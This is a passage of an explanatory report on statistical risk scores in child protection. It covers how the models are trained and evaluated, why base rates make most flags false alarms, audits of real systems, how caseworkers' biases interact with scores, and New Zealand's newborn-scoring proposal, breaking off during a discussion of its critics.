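# Risk scores in child protection: how they are built, how workers use them and how they fail

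## Child protection decisions and what a risk score adds to them

Public child protection agencies receive reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, investigate some of them, and in a small share of cases ask a court for permission to remove a child from home. Since about 2012, agencies in New Zealand, the United States, Denmark and England have built or tried statistical models to help their staff with these decisions. These models use past government records to estimate how likely a child is to suffer abuse or neglect, or to enter care. The worker sees the estimate as a risk score, usually a number or a band such as "high".

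A worker or a small team still makes the decision when a risk score is available, often with too many cases and too little time, and it is not obvious how the score affects their judgement under those conditions. They might defer to a wrong score (automation bias), interpret the rest of the file to fit the score (confirmation bias), or ignore a score that would have helped. How much a score helps or harms depends largely on when it appears in the process, because different people decide at each stage and their mistakes have different consequences.

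### From referral to removal

A case starts with a referral, which is a report to the agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. Most referrals come from people whose jobs bring them into contact with families. In England, the police made 28% of referrals in the year to March 2025 and schools made 21%, according to the Department for Education's *Children in need*.

The next decision, called screening, is whether to investigate. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, describe how it works in one large county in the western United States. A hotline worker takes the call and writes up the referral. A supervisor sends emergencies, such as an infant locked in a car, straight to a duty caseworker or the police, and dismisses calls unrelated to maltreatment. Most of the remaining referrals go to a screening team of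 one facilitator and up to three caseworkers, who work through them in one-hour sessions. The team either screens a referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screens it out, which closes it, perhaps because it contains no allegation of abuse or too little information to act on.

If the team screens the referral in, a caseworker visits the home and interviews the child, the parents and others who know them. The agency then decides whether the evidence substantiates the allegation. Many American states also have a gentler track, often called alternative response, in which a worker assesses the family and offers services without ruling on whether maltreatment took place. After either track, the agency may open a case and stay involved with the family through support or supervision. Removing the child is the last and most serious step, for which the agency usually needs outside approval.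 In Kentucky, for example, it files a petition and a judge has to agree.

The numbers fall quickly between referral and entry into care. American agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the year to September 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's analysis of federal data, *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). The total is an estimate because some states do not report the referrals they screen out. Agencies made a finding of maltreatment for 15.8% of the children they then investigated or assessed. Federal statistics call these 532,228 children victims. Neglect accounts for 65.4% of them and physical abuse for 15.7%, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026). A little over half of the victims received some kind of service. The research organisation Child Trends (2026) reports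 that 167,730 children entered care that year, for any reason.

England's stages have different names, and its referrals include general requests for social care services, so the two countries' percentages are not directly comparable. Local authorities in England received 632,830 referrals in the year to March 2025. They took no further action on 6.5%, and in another 30.8% they assessed the child and found no need for services. Social workers opened 230,590 section 47 enquiries, which are used when they suspect significant harm. These were followed by 72,100 child protection conferences, the meetings that decide whether a child needs a formal protection plan. There was nearly one conference for every two enquiries in 2013 but fewer than one for every three in 2025, so more families now go through an enquiry that does not lead to a conference. Social Care Today's *‘Stark’ figures show 82,910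 children in care in England* (2026) gives the number of children in care as of March 2026.

Workers can make false negative and false positive errors at every stage. A false negative at screening means that nobody visits a child in danger until someone else makes a report. A false positive puts a family through an investigation that Haim and Vaithianathan describe as burdensome and often stigmatising, and it uses up hours that another child needed. The stakes are much higher at the removal stage, where a false negative can end in a child's death and a false positive takes a child away from parents who would have kept that child safe.

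Haim and Vaithianathan expect agencies to tend to investigate too much, because a child's death brings headlines and political pressure while a needless investigation rarely makes the news. They add that this particularly burdens poor families when workers mistake signs of poverty for signs of neglect.

### Judgement, checklists and predictive models

For most of the history of child protection, workers judged risk unaided, using the referral and their own experience. But two experienced workers can read the same file and disagree, and many workers are not experienced. American caseworkers average less than two years in the job. Agencies responded by moving some decisions to teams, which tend to predict risk better than individuals do, and then by introducing formal tools.

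Structured Decision Making (SDM), the most widely used of these tools in the United States, is a set of checklists for different stages of a case. The worker answers standard questions about the child and the household, each answer adds or deducts points, and the total corresponds to a level of risk. Many states and counties use the same points, and agencies do not usually check them against local outcomes. Some SDM forms use criteria instead of a point total. On Kentucky's screening form, a report goes forward for investigation if the worker ticks even one maltreatment criterion, according to the state's staff manual (Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services, *C2.5 Completing the CPS Intake*). Further items set the deadline, which is four hours in the most serious cases.

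A checklist's recommendation may carry little weight with the worker who fills it in. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Child Removal And Reunification* (2024) found that investigators overrode the action recommended by the state's SDM assessments in 73.0% of cases in 2023. The department could give only general reasons for the overrides, not reasons for each case, so nobody can tell whether they made children safer.

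There is also evidence that workers' answers on the form don't always match what they know. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines 2,000 Washington cases in which caseworkers had written ordinary case notes and completed an older checklist, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, which more than 30 states adopted. Among cases whose notes described an unsafe home, 31.5% were rated "no risk" on that checklist item. For economic hardship, the figure was 27.2%. Some of these mismatches may have arisen because workers can write notes and fill in the form at different points in an investigation. A more worrying finding is that the item with the largest upward effect on the overall rating was how well the parents cooperated with the agency, which reflects the worker's relationship with the family at least as much as the child's safety.

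A predictive risk model calculates its score from records that the government already holds, without using the worker's opinion of the family. The call screener enters basic details to identify the people involved, and software retrieves their histories. The best-known example, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has scored hotline referrals since 2016. These models are appealing because no screener can read every old record on every adult in a household during a short meeting, and people overlook things. For example, the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (October 2026) lists failure to link repeated reports among the common criticisms of the state's screening process.

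The model in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied doesn't use what the caller has just said. Screeners must by law decide whether the allegation, if true, amounts to abuse or neglect, but the score is based on the family's past. A grave allegation against parents with no record can therefore come with a low score, and a trivial one against a family with a long record can come with a high score. In both cases the screener has to combine the score with the allegation, without instructions for doing so. The records also reflect human judgement, because they contain earlier workers' decisions and, in some models, checklist ratings.

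### How a model is trained

Developers train a risk score on old cases, for example every referral from several past years. They reconstruct what the databases held about each child on the day the call came in, such as earlier referrals, a parent's convictions and school records. Then they look up what happened to the child over the following year or two. A fitting procedure searches for the weights on the earlier facts that best predict the later outcome.

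In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model multiplies each fact *x* by a weight *b* and adds the results to a constant *b*₀: *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … It then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). More complex methods allow facts to interact, but they also produce a probability. Developers hold back part of the data during fitting and test the finished model on it, because a model can fit the cases it was built on well and still do badly on new ones.

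The main difficulty in building a risk score is choosing the outcome it should predict. Databases don't record harm directly, and much abuse never comes to official attention, so developers have to use a recorded event as a substitute, known as a proxy outcome. Common choices are removal from home, another referral, and a serious injury. Each depends partly on what happened to the child and partly on what officials did. Official decisions can have a large effect on substantiation, another possible proxy. Maine has 15.4 substantiated victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey has 1.2, but as Child Welfare Monitor points out, Maine is unlikely to have more than ten times as much abuse and neglect. A model trained on such data learns patterns in agency decisions as well as risks to children.

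Workers rarely see the raw probability. A common way to simplify it is to rank a large set of past cases by their estimates and divide them into twenty equal groups, scored from 1 for the lowest 5% to 20 for the highest 5%. A new referral gets the score of the group its estimate falls into. The score therefore shows how the referral's estimated risk compares with that of past cases. A score of 20 does not mean that harm is likely. If the proxy outcome is rare, most children who score 20 will never experience it.

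### An invented example with 10,000 children

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 children, of whom 500 (5%) will be harmed. The model flags 60% of the children who will be harmed and 10% of those who will not. These numbers are made up, but the pattern they produce also appears in real systems.

| | Will be harmed | Will not be harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 950 | 1,250 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
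| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model correctly flags 300 children, wrongly flags 950 and misses 200. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who go on to be harmed, is 300 out of 1,250, or 24%. About three in four flags are false alarms, even though the model wrongly flags only one in ten safe children, because safe children far outnumber those who are harmed.

Whether that makes it a bad model depends on how the agency uses the flag. A flagged child is about ten times as likely to come to harm as an unflagged one (24% against 2.3%), which helps a supervisor decide whose file to read first. Removing a child on the basis of a 24% risk would be indefensible. And a worker who assumed that unflagged children were safe would overlook 200 of the 500 children in danger.

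The agency cannot avoid these errors by moving the cut-off either. If a lower cut-off caught 80% of the children who will be harmed and also flagged 25% of the rest, the model would miss only 100 children but wrongly flag 2,375, and its positive predictive value would fall to 14%. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the model's usefulness. The original model classifies 88.5% of the children correctly, while a model that never flagged anybody would classify 95% correctly.

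### A national model with an AUC of 0.94

Developers often sum up a model's quality with the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child with the outcome above a randomly chosen child without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with a high AUC can still miss many children, as an audit of a national system in Latin America shows.

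*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the audit, which the auditing organisation Eticas carried out in 2019 and 2020, without naming the country. The country's model covers 3.9 million children and uses 280 variables from seven government sources, including the census, criminal records and education records. Every month it generates priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with alerts for children whose estimated risk is at the 95th percentile. The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family, as about 3 in every 1,000 children do.

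The reported AUC was 0.94, but at the cut-off that triggers alerts, the model detected 73% of the children who were later separated and scored the other 27% as not at risk.

Both figures can be true because the AUC does not depend on the cut-off. An AUC of 0.94 means that separated children outrank, on average, 94% of the children who stayed at home. A separated child at the 85th percentile of risk gets no alert but still outranks most children in the country, so their score lowers the AUC only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that the detected 73% outrank 98% of the other children on average, and the missed 27% outrank 83%. The AUC is then 0.73 × 0.98 + 0.27 × 0.83, or 0.94. In a national population, many of these comparisons are easy because they are against children who were never at any risk.

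Because separations are rare, most of the model's alerts would be false alarms. If the audit's rates held across all 3.9 million children, about 11,700 would be separated from their families. The model would flag 195,000 children, including around 8,500 of the 11,700, a positive predictive value of a little over 4%. Finding 73% of the cases in 5% of the children is still almost fifteen times better than choosing at random, so the list can help an office decide where to look first. But a caseworker who gives an unflagged child the lowest priority because the model is "94 percent accurate" has misunderstood the number. The auditors recommended that the ministry give its staff the detection rate instead.

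The auditors were more troubled by the model's use of separation as a proxy for a violation of the child's rights. Its developers had tested five candidate proxies and chosen separation because the model could predict it best, not because it was the closest match. Many children suffer badly but never enter a separation programme, because there is no place for them, a judge decides otherwise, or nobody reports them. The alerts therefore tend to identify children who resemble the agency's past cases. Children with a relative who had been through the agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. This may reflect real danger that runs in families, or one contact with the agency may raise the predicted risk for everyone related to the child; the audit could not distinguish between these explanations. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income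 fell.

The developers deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still received higher predictions than others, presumably because other variables carried much of the same information. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents every month, even though the developers had left both groups out of training and testing.

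Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never published it, and the auditors assume the model is still in use.

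## Why a worker under pressure may follow or reinforce a wrong score

A score can be wrong because the software miscalculated it, for instance by missing a parent's conviction. A careful worker could find that mistake in the file. But software that works as designed can also give a high score to a child who will never come to harm. Nothing in the file can prove that score wrong at the time, so the worker can at most give it the right weight alongside the other evidence.

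Psychologists have described several habits that make it harder to check and weigh a score. Much of their evidence comes from pilots, doctors and students, and the most detailed studies of bias in child protection concern workers who had no score. The idea that scores mislead overloaded caseworkers is therefore partly an extrapolation.

### Automation bias

Automation bias produces errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, the worker misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A screener might close a low-scoring referral even though the caller described a child with untreated burns. In an error of commission, the worker acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it, for example by sending an investigator to a family whose high score comes from a stranger's criminal record.

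Much of the early research concerned pilots in highly automated cockpits, who sometimes relied on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. Later studies were set in clinics. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. In their own experiment, 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

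The software helped on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with the limit it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), a participant who had started on the correct side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Only 29 assessments moved from the wrong side to the correct side with the software's help.

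The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so when the advice was wrong, people gave in to it more than 7% of the time. But nobody repeated the task without the software, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency from one fortnight to the next.

There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in these reversals was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points against 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. The size of automation bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

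A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of a heavy caseload. A caseworker with too many families usually has hours or days to make a decision, but may leave old records unread or put off a visit. Whittaker (2017), in *How do child protection practitioners make decisions in real life situations?*, identifies limited knowledge and powerful emotions as further strains. A web experiment with tissue images reproduces neither very well.

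There is a more basic reason to be careful with results from cockpits and clinics. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that pilots and diagnosticians deal with facts that somebody could in principle establish now, such as whether an engine is on fire. A child protection score is a prediction, so a screener can check whether the software read the records correctly but not whether the child will be harmed next year. That might make screeners more dependent on the score, since they have nothing to check it against, or more willing to trust their own guess.

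### Anchoring on the first number

Automation bias in its purest form is all or nothing. Anchoring is a matter of degree: people who have seen a number give answers closer to it than they otherwise would. Researchers often measure it with the "weight of advice":

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A doctor who first estimates 30%, sees advice of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it.

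Anchoring can be reasonable. If advice is sincere and independent of one's own estimate, moving about halfway towards it is generally sensible, and people on average move only about 30% of the way. In a study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, general practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved 54% of the way. In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues estimated the weight of the AI's number at 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. But participants moved towards the AI's number whether it was better or worse than their own.

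If those weights carried over to a hotline, a screener who would have rated a referral 6 out of 20, but saw a score of 16, would rate it about 10 with plenty of time and about 11 in a hurry. Most of the increase would come from seeing the wrong score, since hurrying would add only about one point.

Experience offered some protection. In the fitted model, participants with more than 15 years in pathology gave the AI about 0.18 less weight than those with under five years, but only two of the 28 participants were in the least experienced group. Most American child protection caseworkers would fall in that group because they tend to be new to the job.

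### Confirmation bias in child protection

Confirmation bias affects how people read the rest of the evidence, and there are studies of this in child protection itself. *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work* (Munro, 1999) analysed 45 reports of British child abuse inquiries from 1973 to 1994 and classified each criticism of professionals. A quarter of the reports criticised nobody. In the others, the most persistent complaint was that professionals were slow to revise their view of a family.

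In fourteen cases, staff had investigated an allegation and decided that it was unsubstantiated or that the risk was low. Further allegations followed in all fourteen, and staff investigated them poorly. The social worker for Leanne White, a child who later died, looked into the first report and saw no grounds for concern, then ignored reports from two other sets of neighbours. Inquiries mostly accepted such first assessments as reasonable but criticised staff for not reconsidering them.

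Munro also found that professionals could be properly sceptical, but mainly about evidence that contradicted their view. Ten reports discussed what children had told their social workers. Seven children denied abuse or supported their parents' account of an accident. The social workers believed all seven, but the inquiries later concluded that six had not told the truth. Three children correctly said that someone was abusing them, but nobody believed them.

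Inquiries are held after a disaster, when the warning signs are obvious, and Munro had no comparison group of cases that ended well. Staff may hold on to first impressions just as firmly in thousands of cases where the impression is correct. But two of the 45 inquiries, in Cleveland and Orkney, concerned mass removals of children over suspected sexual abuse, and in those cases workers were too confident that abuse had occurred. Farmer and Owen's separate study of 120 case conferences, which Munro cites, found that later reviews usually endorsed the original assessment even when it was deficient.

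Spratt, Devaney and Hayes (2015), in *In and out of home care decisions*, looked for the same habit under more controlled conditions. They gave 202 social workers in Northern Ireland a case about Dana, a seven-year-old with unexplained injuries, and asked whether she should go into foster care. A randomly chosen half read that her mother would fight a removal in court, and the other half read that her mother was willing to try foster care. The social workers then read that, two years later, Dana was doing well in foster care and her parents had refused help. They were asked whether she should go home. Half of them, again chosen at random, read that Dana wanted to return, and the rest read that she didn't.

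At the first decision, 60.9% opposed foster care. At the second, 94% wanted Dana to stay in foster care. Neither the mother's attitude nor the child's wishes had a statistically significant effect on the choices.

The evidence of confirmation bias comes from the reasons people wrote down. Many of those who kept Dana at home treated her mother's willingness to give her up as a hopeful sign of cooperation, when it could equally suggest indifference. Social workers who read that Dana wanted to stay in foster care cited her views 27 times, sometimes as paramount. Those who read that she wanted to go home cited them 16 times and tended to play them down because of her age, which one gave as "roughly 6 years" when she was about nine.

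This is suggestive, but it depends on how the researchers interpreted one or two sentences per person. A social worker may have sound reasons to keep a child in a good placement and then write a poor justification. The 94% agreement on the second decision also doesn't necessarily show bias, since the parents had done nothing for two years.

Neither study involved a risk score, and how their findings apply to one depends on when the worker sees it. If the score appears before the worker has formed a view, it can become the first impression that shapes how they read everything else. If it appears afterwards, it is one more piece of evidence to accept or explain away. In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers explained away scores that differed from their decisions. The workers said that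 the algorithm put too much emphasis on history or lacked context, and they rarely changed the decision. Those criticisms are often fair, so it is hard to tell bias from good judgement in any single case.

Munro's findings also give a reason to use scores. In 16 of the 45 reports, the inquiry criticised staff for neglecting a family's history, and in eight cases social workers had not looked at their own files. Munro argues that this happens because people with heavy caseloads have more information than they can handle, so they use what comes easily to mind, which is usually vivid, emotional or recent. A score condenses the dull old records that they tend to skip, so a high one could prompt a worker who has already decided that a family is fine to reconsider.

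### Counting the same records twice

A worker who does go back to the file after seeing a score can make a different mistake. In the invented agency with 10,000 children, the model flags 60% of the children who will be harmed and 10% of the others. The flag's likelihood ratio is therefore 6, meaning that a flag is six times as common among children who will be harmed as among the others.

The ratio is realistic. Munro cites an estimate by Browne and Saqi that screening 10,000 children in the general population for known risk factors would correctly identify 33 high-risk cases, miss 7 and wrongly flag 1,195 families. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 7.

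To update a belief, one converts it to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio:

- Before the flag, the risk is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.
- After the flag, the odds are 6 to 19, or 24%.

The worker then opens the file and finds four old referrals and a father's conviction for assault. These records produced the flag, so they add no new information about the child, even though they feel like confirmation. A worker who treats them as fresh evidence of the same strength multiplies the odds by 6 again, to 36 to 19, and the belief rises to about 65%. If a colleague reads the same file and the worker counts the colleague's concern as independent too, the odds reach 216 to 19, or 92%.

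The error can also lead a worker to underestimate risk. An unflagged child in this example has a risk of 2.3%, but a worker who takes the thin file as further reassurance would put it at 1.0%.

Real cases are less clear-cut, because a file usually contains information that the model didn't use, such as a nurse's description of an injury. That information deserves extra weight, as does anything new the caller has said. But a worker who sees only a score from 1 to 20 can't tell which records the model used, and so can't identify what it left out.

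The calculation shows how large the error could be, but not how often workers make it. It also applies only to workers with enough time to read the file. A worker in a great hurry is more likely to stop at the score, while one with a little more time may read just enough of the file to become too sure of the score.

### Defensive practice

Workers may also follow a score they don't believe. Suppose a screener thinks a high score is wrong and closes the referral, and the child is later badly hurt. An inquiry will find the score in the records next to the screener's decision. A needless investigation doesn't put the screener at that risk, so investigating is safer for the screener whether or not the score is right.

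Munro argues in *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection* that when organisations punish mistakes, workers hide them and practise defensively. This behaviour can look like automation bias to an observer, but it needs a different remedy, because training workers to spot wrong scores does little good if they have already spotted them and are afraid to act.

The vignette study offers slight evidence that social workers seek official backing when a decision is contentious. Among workers whose version had the mother threatening to go to court, 28 mentioned involving the court and 21 mentioned formal child protection procedures, compared with 9 and 13 among those whose version had her cooperating. Spratt and colleagues attribute this partly to a wish for such backing. A plainer explanation for some of the difference is that removing a child against a parent's wishes requires a court.

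Being answerable for a decision can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends largely on what workers expect to answer for. If supervisors ask workers to explain their decisions, workers have reason to examine the score, but if supervisors ask only whether the child came to harm, it is safer to agree with any high score. Kentucky's investigators overrode most of their checklist's recommendations, so they evidently did not feel bound by it.

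### Algorithm aversion

Some people instead show algorithm aversion, ignoring a useful tool, often after seeing it make mistakes. In the experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, these people preferred human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. They would also knowingly give up accuracy for some control over the result, and were more willing to use the algorithm when they had that control.

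Researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales, students' grades or which defendants will fail to appear in court. A child protection score is also a forecast, so it is more like those tasks than like a cockpit alarm. When harm is rare, most flags from even a good model are false alarms, so a caseworker who follows them up can stop trusting a model that is performing as its developers promised.

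*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites field studies in which caseworkers resisted tools by overriding recommendations they considered wrong or manipulating the information they entered.

Workers who depart from a score are not necessarily averse to using it, because the score leaves out much of what they know. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers did not object to algorithmic tools on principle, even though the scores seldom changed their decisions. In the Northampton County trial behind *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, giving supervisors a score did change what happened to the children with the highest predicted risk.

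### How a high score can lead to another one

The effects of a wrong score can last well beyond the first decision, because what the agency does next becomes part of the data:

1. A family gets a high score, so a screener is more likely to send the referral for investigation.
2. The investigation creates records: a new assessment, perhaps a finding or a service, and notes from people who are now watching the family.
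3. When someone next reports the family, the model counts the earlier contact and may give a higher score than it would have given otherwise.
4. Developers eventually retrain the model on these cases, using an outcome such as removal, which rarely happens unless the agency has investigated.

An invented example shows how step 4 can distort the model. Suppose 1,000 families have high scores and 1,000 have low scores, but each group contains 50 families with a problem serious enough to justify removal. The agency investigates 80% of the high-scoring families and 30% of the low-scoring ones, and it finds every such problem in the homes it visits. It removes children from 40 high-scoring families and 15 low-scoring ones, and misses 10 dangerous homes in the first group and 35 in the second. Every removal is justified, but a model trained on those removals would rate the high-scoring group 2.7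 times as dangerous as the low-scoring group, when the danger is the same in both.

Allegheny County's model could create a feedback loop because it used a family's earlier child welfare contacts to predict removal and further referrals, as De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. Agencies can also create a loop without a model. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a family's referral qualifies for the screening team if the agency has screened out two or more referrals about them in the previous twelve months. Reports that staff judged not worth investigating make the next one more likely to get a full review.

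The strength of the loop in a given agency has to be measured. Neighbours and teachers still report families that the agency has overlooked, which corrects some of the error. An investigation that finds nothing could lower a later score if the model uses the result, and a service that helps the parents could lower the risk itself. Repeated contact with the agency is also sometimes a sign of repeated danger.

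### Scarce services and inequality in Toronto

Heavy demand affects who gets attention as well as how carefully workers think. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) argues that when an agency ranks families by risk but has room for only a few, scarcity turns a small average difference between two groups into a large difference in their chances of selection, and a more accurate ranking makes this worse.

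In their model, each person has an underlying risk, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average differs between the groups by Δ. The agency sees a score that reflects this risk with accuracy ρ, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect, and selects everyone above a threshold *t*. When *t* is high, the ratio *D* of the two groups' chances of selection grows roughly as

*D* ∝ e^(*t* · ρ · Δ)

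Suppose the groups differ by half a standard deviation in average risk. If the agency ranks families perfectly and can take half of them, a family in the higher-risk group has about a 60% chance of selection and a family in the other group about 40%, a ratio of 1.5. If it can take only 5%, the chances are 7.4% and 2.6%, a ratio of 2.8. With a very noisy score (ρ = 0.2), the ratio at 5% would be only about 1.2, because selection would be nearly random.

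Moon and colleagues ran a test on real records, using 37,201 case notes on 583 families at the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, written between 2022 and 2025. They used a language model, Llama 3.1, to classify each note by whether it documented progress towards the family's service goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that did not. Families served by inner-city teams had an average score of 0.443, compared with 0.385 for those served by outer teams. If only the families with the top 5% of scores could be selected, inner-city families would have a 9.1% chance of selection and the others 3.2%. Adding random noise to the scores narrowed the gap.

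These are calculations of how an agency would allocate help, not observations of an agency doing it. "Risk" here means lack of progress on a service plan, not the chance of abuse. The Toronto ratio is also uncertain, because 5% of 583 families is only about 29. If inner-city families really do need more help, selecting more of them may be right, and adding noise takes help away from families who need it most. The mathematics cannot show whether a gap reflects need, unequal treatment in the past or differences in how workers write their notes. It is also the same whether selection brings welcome support or an unwelcome investigation.

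If the gap comes partly from old patterns of surveillance, though, deferring to the score does more harm as services become scarcer. The whole gap reaches families when workers follow the ranking exactly, and less of it does when they depart from the ranking unsystematically. Moon and colleagues suggest reducing the gap's effect deliberately, by putting high-scoring families into one broad band and drawing lots within it. They acknowledge that the agency would then be less able to tell severe cases from less severe ones.

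### What workers should do if each explanation is right

The explanations make different predictions about wrong scores, especially wrong scores that are too low.

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Worker investigates and overlooks evidence that the family is safe | Worker closes the case and overlooks signs of danger |
| Anchoring | Worker's own estimate moves part of the way up, and further for a bigger error | Estimate moves part of the way down |
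| Confirmation bias, score seen first | Worker reads ambiguous facts as signs of danger | Worker reads them as harmless |
| Confirmation bias, opinion formed first | Worker explains the score away unless it agrees with that opinion | The same |
| Defensive practice | Worker investigates despite doubting the score | Worker investigates anyway if the allegation looks serious |
| Algorithm aversion | Worker decides as if there were no score | The same, so useful scores are wasted too |

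Workers who count the old records twice, once through the score and again when they read them, would be too confident in any decision that agrees with the score. This effect should be strongest among workers who read the records closely. Caseload pressure should increase automation bias if workers check less because of it, though the experiments give only weak support for that.

A good test of why workers follow scores needs some scores that are too high, some that are too low, and a record of what workers would have done without them. A software fault in Allegheny County, which showed screeners errors of both kinds, came unusually close to such a test. Counting how often workers follow high scores is much less informative, because a worker may send an investigator out of trust in the machine, out of fear of an inquiry, or after reading the file and agreeing with the score.

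## New Zealand: a model to score newborns, stopped before use

New Zealand was one of the first countries to consider predictive scoring in child protection. Its most ambitious plan was to score children at birth, before anyone had reported a concern about them. The Ministry of Social Development, which at the time ran both the benefit system and the child protection agency, commissioned a model from a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist then at the University of Auckland. In October 2012 the government announced that it would develop and trial the idea. Its literature review had found no other jurisdiction doing anything similar.

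### The 2012 model

The first version of the model covered only families receiving a main welfare benefit. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012), in *Vulnerable Children*, used linked benefit and child protection records for 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had started a period on a benefit before the child turned two. The model estimated each child's chance of having a substantiated finding of neglect or of emotional, physical or sexual abuse by age five. It produced a new score whenever a benefit period began or the caregivers changed, so a child's score could rise if, for example, a parent's new partner had a history of neglecting children.

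The team fitted the model on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. They began with 224 candidate variables, and an automatic procedure kept 132. They used probit regression, which resembles logistic regression but converts the weighted sum into a probability with the normal curve. More than four-fifths of the variables described the main caregiver or their partner, according to *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015), a bulletin from the New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse. These variables included whether the caregiver had been abused as a child.

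The AUC was 0.76, which the team called "fair, approaching good" and compared with the accuracy of mammograms. The comparison is a little generous, because a doctor can follow up a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, while nobody can test a newborn for future abuse. Still, the score separated children well at the extremes. About 48% of children in the highest-scoring tenth had a finding by age five, compared with about 2% in the lowest.

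The team estimated what would happen each year if the government offered help to the families with the highest scores:

| Group offered help | Children | Later finding | No finding | Share of all New Zealand children with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of risk | 1,425 | 681 | 744 | 21% |
| Top 20% | 3,284 | 1,211 | 2,073 | 37% |
| Top 30% | 5,398 | 1,624 | 3,773 | 49% |

Even the narrowest group contains more false positives than true positives, and the widest misses half of the children with findings. The model also predicted physical or sexual abuse less well (AUC 0.68) than neglect (0.79). Findings of physical or sexual abuse were made for 1.7% of the children, compared with 9.4% for emotional abuse, so the overall score mostly reflects the less violent categories.

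Vaithianathan and colleagues had voluntary help in mind, such as regular home visits by a nurse. They assumed that visits would cut findings by 46%, as in an overseas programme, and put the cost at $48,000 per finding avoided for the top 20% and $32,000 for the top 10%. The second figure appears to be a mistake. A 46% cut in the 341 expected findings would avoid 157 and leave 184, but the team's table reverses these two numbers. Correcting this raises the cost to about $37,000. Targeting the highest scores still looks cheaper, provided that families chosen by an algorithm respond to the visits as well as those in the overseas programme did.

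### Tim Dare's ethical review

The team had asked for a full ethical evaluation before anyone used the model. The ministry commissioned several reviews, and Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, wrote the main one. The 2012 report lists Dare as the project team's ethicist, so he was not a complete outsider, but the ministry also had three other reviewers examine his work.

Dare (2013), in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, concluded that using the model would be ethically justified if the government addressed 17 recommendations. He argued that the model's drawbacks have to be weighed against those of the alternatives, because social workers already judge which families are dangerous, and they also make mistakes and invade privacy. He also argued that rights should not automatically override other considerations, because rights conflict in child protection,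 as when a parent's right to privacy interferes with a child's right to protection.

Dare's most important recommendation was that families should be free to refuse help. Many high-scoring parents would never harm their children, and he wanted staff training to stress that these families had done nothing wrong. He advised the ministry to show scores only to senior, experienced staff, use the least intervention that would work, and make contact with high-risk families look as much as possible like contact with anyone else. He also wanted existing routes to help, such as a concerned nurse or teacher, to stay open for children the model missed.

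Dare also anticipated confirmation bias. He recommended training staff to guard against it when they dealt with high-scoring families, and leaving experienced professionals free to decide how to act on a score. He said the ministry should manage resources and workloads so that it could respond to the risks it identified. That would have been difficult to guarantee, since the model was partly a way to ration scarce services.

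### Emily Keddell's objections

Emily Keddell, a social work academic at the University of Otago, questioned whether the model was predicting abuse at all. In *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, Keddell (2016) focused on the outcome used to train it, which was a substantiated finding. Such a finding exists only if someone reports a family, the agency investigates and a social worker decides that the evidence is good enough. The ministry's analysts later conceded much of this. They said they would not rely on substantiation alone because it varied with local resources, office culture and opinions about which concerns deserved a finding.

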